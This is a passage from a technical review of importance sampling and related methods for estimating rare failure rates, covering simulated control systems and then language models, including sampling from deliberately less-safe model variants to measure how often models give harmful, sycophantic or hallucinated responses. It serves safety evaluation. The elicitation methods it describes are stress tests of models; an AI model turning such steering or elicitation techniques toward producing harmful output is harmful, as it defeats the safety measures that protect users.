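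In five million ordinary runs, the failure rate was 25.3 per million when the torque took one of five fixed values, and 19.6 per million when it followed a normal distribution. Each method was then tested with 50,000 runs, in which ordinary testing would expect about one failure. The table shows the average absolute error over ten repetitions, as a percentage of the true rate. The algorithm that learns from complete runs resembles policy-gradient reinforcement learning, and the one that learns values resembles Q-learning. Ordinary testing had an error of about 100% for both types of torque.

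| Method | Fixed torques: 1 adversary | 2 | 4 | Normal torques: 1 adversary | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 51 | 62 | 52 | 52 | 25 | 34 |
| Learning from complete runs | 22 | 18 | 11 | 51 | 10 | 14 |
| Learning values | 43 | 35 | 37 | 56 | 30 | 34 |

With normal torques and a single adversary, learning from complete runs gave estimates that were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only two percentage points across the ten repetitions. Each repetition tended to find one direction of falling and miss the other. The estimates agreed so closely that they would have looked precise to an evaluator who did not know the true rate.

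Using two adversaries solved the problem and reduced the average error to 10%. The algorithm assigns each run to the adversary most likely to have produced it, and each adversary learns only from its own runs. As a result, one specialised in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right. If the errors are roughly normal, ordinary testing would need about 3.2 million runs, 65 times as many, to match that accuracy.

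The reference rates have errors too. The rate for fixed torques was estimated from about 127 failures, so its relative error is about 9%. The best method for that case gave estimates that were apparently above the reference in every repetition, by 11% on average, so the reference may be too low.

Learning values worked worse than learning from complete runs in every column. Corso and colleagues suggest that the adversaries failed to specialise because they shared a store of old runs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that action values learned from old data, by Retrace or any other method, will produce a good μ. In early trials, both algorithms also failed when the disturbances had many dimensions.

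### State-dependent proposals on longer runs

Delecki and colleagues kept the state-dependent adversary but changed how it learns. When μ is far from ideal, a few runs with very large weights can dominate a weighted update. Their method instead maintains a set of runs and refits μ to them, counting each run equally. Each round works as follows:

1. For every run in the set, draw a new run from the current μ.
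2. Replace the old run with the new one with probability min(1, w′/w), where w and w′ are the trajectory weights of the old and new runs multiplied by a smoothed failure score.
3. Adjust μ to make the runs in the updated set more likely.

The smoothed score rises from 0 to 1 around the failure threshold, so the adversary can also learn from near misses. The replacement rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling distributions that are hard to sample directly. The rule gradually moves the set towards the ideal proposal, which contains only π's failures, in their natural proportions. The final estimate uses the actual failure indicator and the weights of all the runs.

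The experiments tested the method on a pendulum and three larger systems. In the crosswalk test, the adversary controls a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in how an autonomous car perceives the pedestrian. In the aircraft test, it controls how fast an intruding aircraft climbs or descends. In the F-16 test, it adds errors to the orientation and rotation measurements used by a system meant to level the wings and pull up before the plane hits the ground.

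Each reference rate comes from ten million ordinary runs, and each estimate used 50,000 runs. The errors in the table are percentages of the reference rate, again averaged over ten repetitions.

| System | Steps | Failures per million | Ordinary runs | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues | Delecki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 19.6 | 81 | 53 | 47 | 6 |
| Crosswalk | 100 | 59.0 | 28 | 22 | 41 | 9 |
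| Aircraft | 40 | 22.3 | 54 | 26 | 91 | 18 |
| F-16 | 200 | 65.9 | 74 | 113 | 94 | 9 |

By the same conversion, the errors in the last column imply savings of about 18-fold for the aircraft, 24-fold for the F-16, 27-fold for the crosswalk and 180-fold for the pendulum. The pendulum figure is the least certain, because the 6% error is no larger than the reference rate's error of about 7%.

The learned proposals were also easy to interpret. In the F-16 test, μ increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. In the aircraft test, it generated intruders from both above and below, whereas the cross-entropy method generated more from below.

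Ten repetitions are too few to rank the methods precisely. Ordinary testing should have an average error of about 45% on both the crosswalk and the F-16, but its measured errors were 28% and 74%. The earlier algorithm's results on the aircraft and the F-16 are harder to attribute to chance, because its estimates there averaged only about a tenth of the true rate. However, the earlier algorithm's pendulum error is close to the error Corso and colleagues found with a single adversary, so the comparison may not have used their better version, which has several adversaries.

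### Adaptive stress testing with weights

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to find a system's most likely failures. At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's natural probability as a reward, plus a bonus if the system fails. The method produces a set of failing runs, often very similar to one another, but does not estimate how often failures happen.

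Lipkis and Agogino (2023) add such an estimate in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. They draw each disturbance from its natural distribution and, 95% of the time, add the disturbance that the trained adversary recommends. The weights correct for this change. They call the procedure importance resampling, but it generates and weights new runs, whereas Schlegel and colleagues' method redraws stored transitions.

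The test case is an aircraft landing in gusty wind. Its starting distance from the runway's centre line has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each of ten steps adds a random drift with a standard deviation of 0.03. The landing fails if the aircraft ends up more than 1 from the centre line. The aircraft does not steer, so a formula gives the exact failure rate, 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, or about one failure in 2.5 trillion landings. Ten million weighted runs gave an estimate of 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low, with a computed standard error of 1.38 × 10⁻¹³.

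With ten million runs, the estimate comes impressively close to a very small failure rate, but its computed standard error is much too small. The method changes the distribution of gusts but not that of starting positions, which account for more than half of the variance in where the aircraft lands. Half of all failures start more than 0.53 from the centre line, which is over five standard deviations, and only about one in ten million natural starts is that far out. Even with a perfect choice of gusts, the true standard error would be about three times the failure rate. The computed error is smaller because the sample contains hardly any of the starts that cause the variance. Changing the distribution of starts as well, as the zero-variance rule requires, would solve the problem.

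Lipkis and Agogino also found that partly trained adversaries consistently gave estimates that were too low, so the evaluator has to check that training has converged. For combining several known failures, they recommend choosing one at the start of each run and following it throughout, because switching at every step between a drift to the left and a drift to the right, for example, would make the two cancel out.

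### A walking robot and a physical arm

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to evaluate a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. At each step, the evaluator places a bump or hollow near the robot, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height. The target distribution π is uniform over these combinations, while the sampling distribution μ is uniform for 1% of draws and otherwise proportional to a network's risk scores. If no score exceeds 0.3, or if a guard on the accumulated weight is triggered, the evaluator draws uniformly and the ratio for that step is 1.

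The network learned from the outcomes of earlier runs, with the last four steps before each failure labelled as dangerous. Test runs lasted up to 30 steps. He and colleagues estimated the original policy's failure rate at 0.000358 from 119,990 weighted runs. At that rate, observing one failure takes about 2,800 ordinary runs on average, and observing a hundred takes about 280,000.

The same number of ordinary runs would contain about 43 failures and give a relative error of 15%. Failures were at least 16 times as common under μ, since 681 of the original policy's failing runs became successes when the improved policy faced the same conditions. The resulting gain in precision depends on how much the weights of the failing runs varied. He and colleagues say the variance reduction must be assessed from the actual weights and outcomes, and they don't mention a check against ordinary runs when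 describing the evaluation. Such a check seems feasible, since they ran about 120,000 episodes for each of at least eleven versions of the system.

The estimated failure rate fell to 0.000147 after six rounds of training. In the improved system, a specialist policy takes over when the network's risk score is high. The same network also selected the specialist's training data and the test conditions. If it gave some danger too low a risk score, the specialist would train on that danger too rarely and might not take over when it arose, and the test would seldom include it. The importance weights correct for the test's undersampling on average, but a finite sample could miss the danger and overstate the improvement.

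He and colleagues also tested a physical arm that places a banana on a plate, using μ to choose the objects' initial positions. Fifty trials gave a failure rate of 11.15% for the original policy, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. The effective sample size, which is calculated from the weights of all trials, including successful ones, was only 12.4. The interval is still about as narrow as one from 140 ordinary trials, but with so few trials it can't account for rare, heavily weighted failures that didn't occur.

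This study does use importance resampling in the earlier sense, but only to draw training data, not to estimate failure rates.

### Vehicle tests in 2025 and 2026

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based sampler on a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found failures where ordinary simulation found none. Earlier demonstrations had used simpler academic driving models, such as the one controlling the car in the crosswalk test by Delecki and colleagues. The result makes it more plausible that these methods can work on real driving software, but finding failures does not establish how often they occur.

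The term "failure rate" can be misleading in this literature. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses it for the share of generated simulations that end in a collision, which measures how efficiently the generator produces failures. A generator whose simulations all ended in collisions would score 100% whether the vehicle crashed once in a thousand trips or once in a billion. The paper also measures how closely the generated failures match the true distribution of failures and how much of its variety they cover. Both properties are useful in a proposal distribution.

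*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimates failure probabilities for a car with adaptive cruise control and for a quadrotor. Its method learns which starting conditions lead to failure, then samples more heavily from them. For one test problem, 100 million ordinary samples gave a reference failure rate of 0.00845, with a relative error of about 0.1%. The error of the importance-sampling estimate shrank roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of samples, compared with 1/√n for ordinary sampling. But failures are not very rare in this problem, and about 12,000 ordinary samples would give a relative error of 10%.

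*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. It also cites an analysis of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving benchmark, which found that the scoring counts many failures the tested vehicle did not cause and misses some kinds of accident. Importance weights can't correct either scoring error, because they reweight the runs without changing which ones are labelled failures.

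### Horizon, kinds of failure and independent checks

The table compares the main studies. The savings for Uesato and colleagues are based on their factor-of-three standard, and those in the next two rows are based on the approximate conversion from average errors.

| Study | Ratios multiplied per run | Kinds of failure | Source of the true rate | Saving in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 1 | Not counted | 5 and 20 million ordinary runs | 14 and 34 times |
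| Corso and colleagues, two adversaries, normal torques | 20 | 2 | 5 million ordinary runs | About 65 times |
| Delecki and colleagues | 20 to 200 | 2 for the pendulum, not counted for the others | 10 million ordinary runs | About 18 to 180 times |
| Lipkis and Agogino | 10 | 2 | Exact formula | Unclear, as the computed error is unreliable |
| He and colleagues, walking robot | Up to 30 | Not counted | No independent check reported | Not reported |

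Estimates could be accurate even over a long horizon. On the F-16, the best method had an error of 9% with 200 ratios in each weight. On the aircraft, the algorithm by Corso and colleagues missed most of the failure probability with only 40 ratios in each weight. A good adversary may need to change the disturbances substantially at only a few critical moments, which leaves most ratios close to 1. Changing only the start avoids the long product of ratios, but it cannot make failures more common when they depend on chance events later in the run.

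Missing a kind of failure harmed the estimates more than a long run did. The evaluators knew that the pendulum could fall in two directions, so they could recognise an estimate that covered only one, but nobody has a full list of the ways a commercial truck or a walking robot can fail.

The independent checks cover only part of the range of failure rates that evaluators would want to estimate with these methods. Checking an estimate by counting failures requires enough ordinary runs to see many of them, so the rarest failure checked this way is the humanoid's, at about one in 110,000 episodes. For much lower rates, the only check in these studies is the exact formula for an aircraft that does not steer.

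## Estimating rare outputs of language models

As in language model training, each action is the next token and the state is the text so far, including the prompt. A run is a complete response. The target policy π is the deployed model together with its sampling settings. The behaviour policy μ is a variant that produces the unwanted output more often. A judge, usually another language model, assigns the failure indicator based on the finished response.

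Even very low failure rates matter because language models can produce so many responses. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). At that volume, a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would appear about 2,500 times a day.

The trajectory weight W of a response is the product of its token ratios. Adding a token to the text is deterministic, so the product rule would give an estimate with zero variance. To apply it, the evaluator would need the chance that the response goes on to fail after each possible next token. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that nobody can compute this chance exactly because it requires a sum over all possible continuations. GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257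 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, so practical methods have to use something that takes less computation.

### Which probabilities to record

For every sampled token, the evaluator needs the probability with which μ drew it and the probability π would have given it in deployment. The sampling software can record the first during sampling, and computing the second takes one pass of π over the finished text. Both are usually reported as logarithms, so log W is the sum over tokens of the log probability under π minus the log probability under μ. The token that ends the response is also an action, so the sum must include it. If a company offers its model only through a service that withholds these probabilities, outsiders cannot compute W.

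Sampling settings such as temperature change these probabilities. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the sampler draws a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that in the three-step example the risky token has a probability of 0.01 at each step when the temperature is 1. At temperature 0.5, that probability falls to about 0.0001, and the failure rate falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. An evaluator who scored the responses at temperature 1 for a system deployed at 0.5 would overstate its failure rate by a factor of a million.

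Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a total probability of p and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.95, the model in the example would never choose the risky token, so its failure rate would be 0, but weights computed from the unfiltered probabilities would still give a failure rate of one in a million. If μ uses nucleus sampling and π does not, the estimate can be too low, because μ never produces responses containing a token outside its nucleus.

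The weights are also wrong if the software reports token probabilities from before the rescaling. If the tokens that μ keeps have 98% of the original probability at each step, each ratio is about 2% too high, and the weight of a 100-token response is about 7.5 times its correct value. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the remedy, which is to have the sampler report the distribution it actually drew the token from.

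The mismatch between different software, which also occurs in training, distorts the importance ratios. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to numerical precision, differences in low-level routines, and the order in which the programs add numbers, which matters because computers round after each addition. The average difference in a token's probability is small, but according to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the largest can reach 1.0, which means that one program assigns a probability of about 1 to a token that the other considers almost impossible.

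These papers are about training, where a cap on each token's ratio limits the effect of errors in the logged probabilities. A failure-rate estimate multiplies all the ratios without caps. If each logged probability had an independent random error of 2%, the weight of a 400-token response would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. The evaluator can avoid much of this error by scoring responses under both π and μ with the same software that serves users and generated the samples. Sampling responses from π and scoring them again with π in place of μ will reveal any remaining mismatch, since every ratio should then be 1.

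### Changing the inputs

A rare output can come from an unusual prompt or from an unlikely draw of tokens in response to an ordinary one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied unusual prompts and named the task low probability estimation. Their models always choose the most likely token, so only the input is random. The importance weight is therefore the input's probability under its natural distribution divided by its probability under the altered one, and it does not include the model's token probabilities.

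Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would choose one particular token next. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or Python tokens drawn independently. For each model and distribution, they measured the true rates on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then tested up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could call the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

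Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first looks at each input position separately and favours tokens that, to a linear approximation, raise the target token's logit. The second weights whole inputs, sampling in proportion to

p(x) exp(M(x)/T)

where p(x) is the natural probability of input x, M(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the method favours high logits. It takes a random walk through the inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

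The other two methods extrapolate from activations, the numbers a model computes internally, and don't need to find an input that triggers the event. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so that n recorded activations can be recombined into n² artificial ones. About 1,000 samples can then be enough to detect a one-in-a-million event if both parts contribute equally to it, but recombining parts doesn't help if the event depends on only one of them.

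The table shows the average loss of each method, where lower is better. For a true rate p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which penalises underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
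| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and on the largest model the random walk over whole inputs clearly did better than the other methods. The errors were still large. A single estimate with a loss of 1.48 is either about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. Quadratic logit decomposition improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling, because the two parts of the activation are not really independent.

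Many estimates were 0, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a real evaluator would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests with a loss that stays finite at 0 and needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned 0. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the rates, most of all for the rarest events.

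Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that repeatedly discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the others and moves the copies at random. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. Its estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition but more scattered from token to token. The new method did better or about as well under losses that treat over- and underestimates alike. Quadratic logit decomposition did better under losses that penalize underestimates heavily, because of its upward bias. Someone screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias, but would have to choose the loss before comparing methods.

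Wu and Hilton use an example to argue that extrapolation is still worth studying, even though it did worse. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, the probability of any particular hash is easy to calculate, but no search could find an input that produces it. They also acknowledge that their events are unrealistic, since a developer could filter out a single unwanted token. The failures people worry about involve long stretches of text or actions in the outside world.

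### Changing the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to a fixed query. They first sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models, without adding wording to get past the safety training. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful response.

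| Model | Single most-likely response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one response per request would miss most of these failures. It could also rank the models wrongly, since Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until there were about 1,000 responses per request.

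To estimate the rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues let μ be a less safe version of the same model, made by shifting the model's internal activations by an adjustable amount. They draw responses from μ, count a response as a failure if the judge labels it harmful, and compute the ordinary importance sampling estimate.

A larger shift produces more harmful responses but also makes μ less like π, so the weights vary more. The method controls this variance in three ways.

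The first is to mix the two models at every token, drawing from π with probability α and from the altered model otherwise. No token ratio can then exceed 1/α. This resembles defensive importance sampling but gives weaker protection, because it limits each token's ratio instead of the whole weight. With α = 0.1, the weight of a three-token response could still reach 1,000.

The second is to sample only the beginning of the response from μ and the rest from π, which makes all the later ratios exactly 1. This works well if the first few words largely determine whether the response will be harmful, but helps less if the harmful part comes later. In the three-step example, if μ always takes the risky action at the first step and π chooses the other two actions, a relative error of 10% requires about a million runs. If μ took the risky action at all three steps, one run would be enough.

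The third is to use the cross-entropy method to choose the size of the shift, α and the handover point together. Angell and colleagues sample responses with randomly chosen settings for a tenth of the requests, apply the method to those responses, and then use the selected settings for all the requests. On every model, the selected μ gave a lower mean squared error than the alternatives they tried. As with the delivery robot, though, the method is not guaranteed to find the lowest variance.

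The estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Similar tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B covered hallucination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The advantage over ordinary sampling was largest when the behaviour was rarest.

The agreement is little evidence about rates below about one in 10,000, the rate at which 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful response on average. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful response in the ordinary samples. If a request's true rate is one in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that its 10,000 samples contain at least one harmful response. The comparison then includes the request, with a reference rate at least ten times too high.

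Some published estimates are far below this range. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², and a paraphrase raised it to 0.0015. The higher figure is easy to check by ordinary sampling, and Angell and colleagues confirmed that the paraphrases they rated most dangerous produced harmful responses much sooner. Nobody has checked the lower figure, and the true probability could be much higher if μ rarely produces the kind of harmful response that π is most likely to give.

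### Interpolating between two models

Logit path extrapolation, published in May 2026, also uses a less safe variant but no importance weights. It builds a series of models between the variant and the original by averaging their logits at every token:

β × (logit from the original) + (1 − β) × (logit from the variant)

The model is the variant at β = 0 and the original at β = 1. The evaluator measures how often the in-between models comply with a harmful request, using values of β at which compliance is still common enough to observe. The evaluator then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extends it to β = 1 to estimate the original's compliance rate.

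The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B and a variant that rarely refuses, using requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They selected requests that the original model refused in all of 100 attempts, then tested whether the estimates could distinguish requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. Each response requires running both models, so the reduction in computation is probably closer to 15-fold.

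This result concerns ranking, because the score was the chance that a request from the first group receives a higher estimate than one from the second. It would stay the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The method also did better than importance sampling, but the version tested here drew all its samples from the variant, without the mixing, handover or tuning that Angell and colleagues use. How the method compares with their full version is still unknown.

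An importance sampling estimate has the right expected value for any μ that satisfies the support condition. The extrapolated estimate is right only if the logarithm of the rate really follows a straight line, which the developers observed but did not derive. In the three-step example, it follows a curve. Suppose the variant takes the risky action half the time:

| β | Probability of the risky action | Failures per million runs |
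|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 125,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.241 | 13,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 762 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

A line through the exact rates at β = 0 and β = 0.25 gives 19 failures per million for the original, while a line through those at 0.25 and 0.5 gives 2.3. More precise measurements would not remove this error, but they would let the evaluator use values of β closer to 1, where the curve is straighter.

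The fitting procedure adds a smaller bias because it stops at the first β with no compliant responses. If the true rate at some β is 1%, 100 attempts have a 37% chance of producing no compliant responses. If the fit includes that β only when at least one response complies, the measured rate there averages 1.6%.

One critic was concerned that the variant might fail differently from the original. Suppose the original calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the variant says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. Moving towards the variant makes only "numbskull" more common, so extrapolating the line back to the original gives an estimate of one in a million, when the true rate of insults is 11 times higher. Training the variant to fail more often might not help, because it could learn to raise one insult's logit until it outweighed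 everything the original contributed.

The critic had earlier suggested combining the models in a way that limits how much more likely any token can become than under the original. With a limit of 2, a token with a probability of 0.001 could rise to at most 0.002. The developers liked the idea but replied that it was a way to choose a proposal distribution for importance sampling, not a form of extrapolation. The critic agreed that this was its purpose, but thought it might also improve the extrapolation if the straight-line trend survived. In importance sampling, the limit prevents weights from becoming too small but doesn't prevent very large ones, which occur when μ makes a token much less likely than π does.

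### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Another kind of extrapolation starts from a sample of queries and predicts the worst one that users will send. Jones and colleagues take this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. If a fraction F(τ) of queries have an elicitation probability of at most τ, then the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

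1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 exceeds τ, an evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment with 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The evaluator therefore has to extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the sample to riskier ones outside it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests which shapes the tail can have.

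Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of how common such queries are when fewer than one in m exceed the threshold, where m is the number of queries in the evaluation. Forecasts from a fitted Gumbel (extreme-value) tail were effective. A log-normal distribution slightly underestimated the riskiest queries, so it severely underestimated how common they are. As with logit interpolation, a small error in the assumed shape can cause a large error in the final estimate.

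Logit interpolation extrapolates from one model to another for a fixed request, whereas this forecast extrapolates from one set of queries to a larger one for a fixed model. The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each evaluation query. Estimating these by repeated sampling took too much compute, so Jones and colleagues substituted the probability of particular completions or keywords. Importance sampling could give better estimates.

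Angell and colleagues tried this with 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. They used 30% of these 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first and a random split would usually put paraphrases of the same request in both. They also used the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so the forecast for any threshold above the highest observed risk would be 0.

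### Rarer events and closed models

Yang and colleagues criticise the earlier importance sampling work for needing examples of the failure to construct and tune μ, because these are hard to obtain when the failure is very rare. Their own μ is a copy of the model with altered parameters. They train it on a smooth substitute for the failure indicator, so training can start before any failure has occurred. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and its strength changes with the effective sample size.

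They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, using over 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for the training of μ. These independent checks cover much rarer events than those in the driving and robot studies, but the estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events.

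The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues samples only from π, so it doesn't need a second model or token ratios. It starts many responses with equal weights and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the responses by how likely they seem to fail, then copies responses in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. Each group keeps its total weight, divided equally among the responses now in it. The estimate is the sum of the final weights of the failing responses.

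With 2,000 runs of the three-step example, about 20 take the risky action first, with a total weight of 0.01. The method expands them to 1,000 runs with a weight of 10⁻⁵ each. About ten of these take the risky action again, and the method expands those to 1,000 runs with a weight of 10⁻⁷ each. About ten of these then fail, which gives an estimate of one in a million. A relative error of 10% takes about 50,000 runs. Plain counting needs 100 million runs for the same error, and sampling from a μ that chooses evenly needs 700.

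The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but it is efficient only if the groups separate promising responses from the rest. Liu and colleagues form the groups using the model's internal activations and report gains on safety-related tasks with small and large models. Because the samples come from π's own distribution, the evaluator can reuse them if the definition of failure changes. A μ designed for the old definition might rarely produce the new failures.

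Companies usually withhold the parameters, activations and full token probabilities of their most capable models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour from prompts and responses alone. The method turns random numbers into prompts using a second, open model, then moves step by step towards prompts that produce more extreme behaviour. If a tenth of the prompts at each of six successive levels reach the next, the estimated probability of the most extreme behaviour is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

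Eshra and colleagues applied the method to ten open models and, for excessively long responses only, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The probabilities refer to the artificial prompt distribution and change if a different open model constructs it. They say that they do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The method could therefore rank two models under identical conditions, but it can't estimate how many of a company's users will encounter the behaviour.

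### Long agent runs

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of these methods on long runs of an agent that uses tools. Yang and colleagues give agents as their motivation, with examples such as deleting a production database, but checking their estimates took so many samples that they could study only small models. Logit path extrapolation was tested on single responses, though its developers say it would work with any pass-or-fail test, including tests of conversations with several turns.

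Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations but do not test it. A simulated user writes the replies, and the formula multiplies the model's token ratios over all turns. The probabilities of the user's replies and of an agent's tool results cancel, like those of any other environment, as long as the simulator and the tools behave identically under π and μ. The estimate applies to conversations with the simulated user, who may be more patient or less devious than real users.

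Output length is the main statistical obstacle. Even a mean squared ratio of 1.001 per token gives a mean squared weight of about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens. Models that reason before they answer make this worse, because the answer depends on the reasoning tokens and the weight has to include all of them, even if the judge reads only the answer.

An evaluator could try to limit the number of ratios by letting μ act only at a few decisions, such as whether to run a command that deletes files, and letting π write everything else. This would extend the handover used by Angell and colleagues, but it would miss failures that develop gradually over many ordinary-looking steps. The weighted ensemble method avoids the product of ratios, but it requires copying half-finished runs. For an agent, the evaluator would have to copy the files, databases and other programs the agent has changed, as well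 as the text. That is feasible in a contained test environment, but usually not when the agent is working with live services.

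## Checking the estimate before relying on it

An estimated failure rate can be far too low even when its standard error is small, because the evaluator computes the standard error only from failures that occurred in the test. A reviewer should therefore first ask whether the test could have missed a kind of failure, then check the weights, the failure labels and the confidence interval.

### Failures that the test never produced

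Suppose the three-step example has a second way to fail: a fault in the environment causes a failure in one in a million runs where the agent takes three safe actions. Under π, 97% of runs consist of three safe actions, so the fault adds 0.97 failures per million runs and raises the true failure rate to 1.97 in a million.

An evaluator who runs the even-handed μ 3,000 times will almost certainly miss the fault. Only one run in eight has three safe actions, so the fault occurs about once in 8 million runs, and the chance of seeing it in 3,000 is about 1 in 2,700. If it doesn't appear, about 375 runs fail, all from three risky actions. The estimate is then close to one in a million with a relative standard error of about 5%, but the true rate is 20 standard errors higher.

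The estimator is still unbiased. One test in 2,700 includes the fault, and in that test the failing run has a weight of 7.76 and the estimate rises to about 2,600 in a million. Averaged over many tests, these high estimates make up the missing 0.97 in a million, but a single test will nearly always give the low figure. The true standard error is about a thousand times the computed one.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing happens in a simple continuous case. The variable x has a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if x is above γ or below −kγ. The evaluator knows only about the upper failures and samples from a normal distribution centred on γ. Unless the number of runs grows exponentially with γ, the estimate settles at the probability of the upper failures alone,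 and its computed relative error stays small. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, for example, a thousand runs would typically give an estimate of about 32 failures per million with a relative error of 7%. The true rate is 1,382 per million, and in nearly all of those failures x is below −3.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, explain more generally that with a poor proposal and too few runs, the estimator approximates the probability of a smaller event inside the failure event. Here the smaller event is failure through three risky actions.

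Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate estimate takes roughly exp(D) runs, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of μ from the ideal proposal, which contains only π's failures. This rule assumes that the logarithms of the weights of π's failures are all fairly close to their average. They aren't in the example with the fault, where the rule gives 3,600 runs, far too few.

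Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace this rule with an exact condition. As the failure rate p shrinks and the number of runs n grows, the estimate is accurate if and only if

W/(np)

becomes negligible for almost every failure that π would produce. This ratio is the amount that one such run would add to the estimate, as a share of the true rate. With 3,000 runs it is about 0.001 for a failure through three risky actions and about 1,300 for the fault.

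Although the theorem is about limits, a reviewer can apply its idea to failures that haven't occurred by writing down a plausible failing run, computing its weight under μ, and dividing that weight by n. If the result is larger than the whole estimate, the test had little chance of measuring that kind of failure.

### Mixing in runs of π

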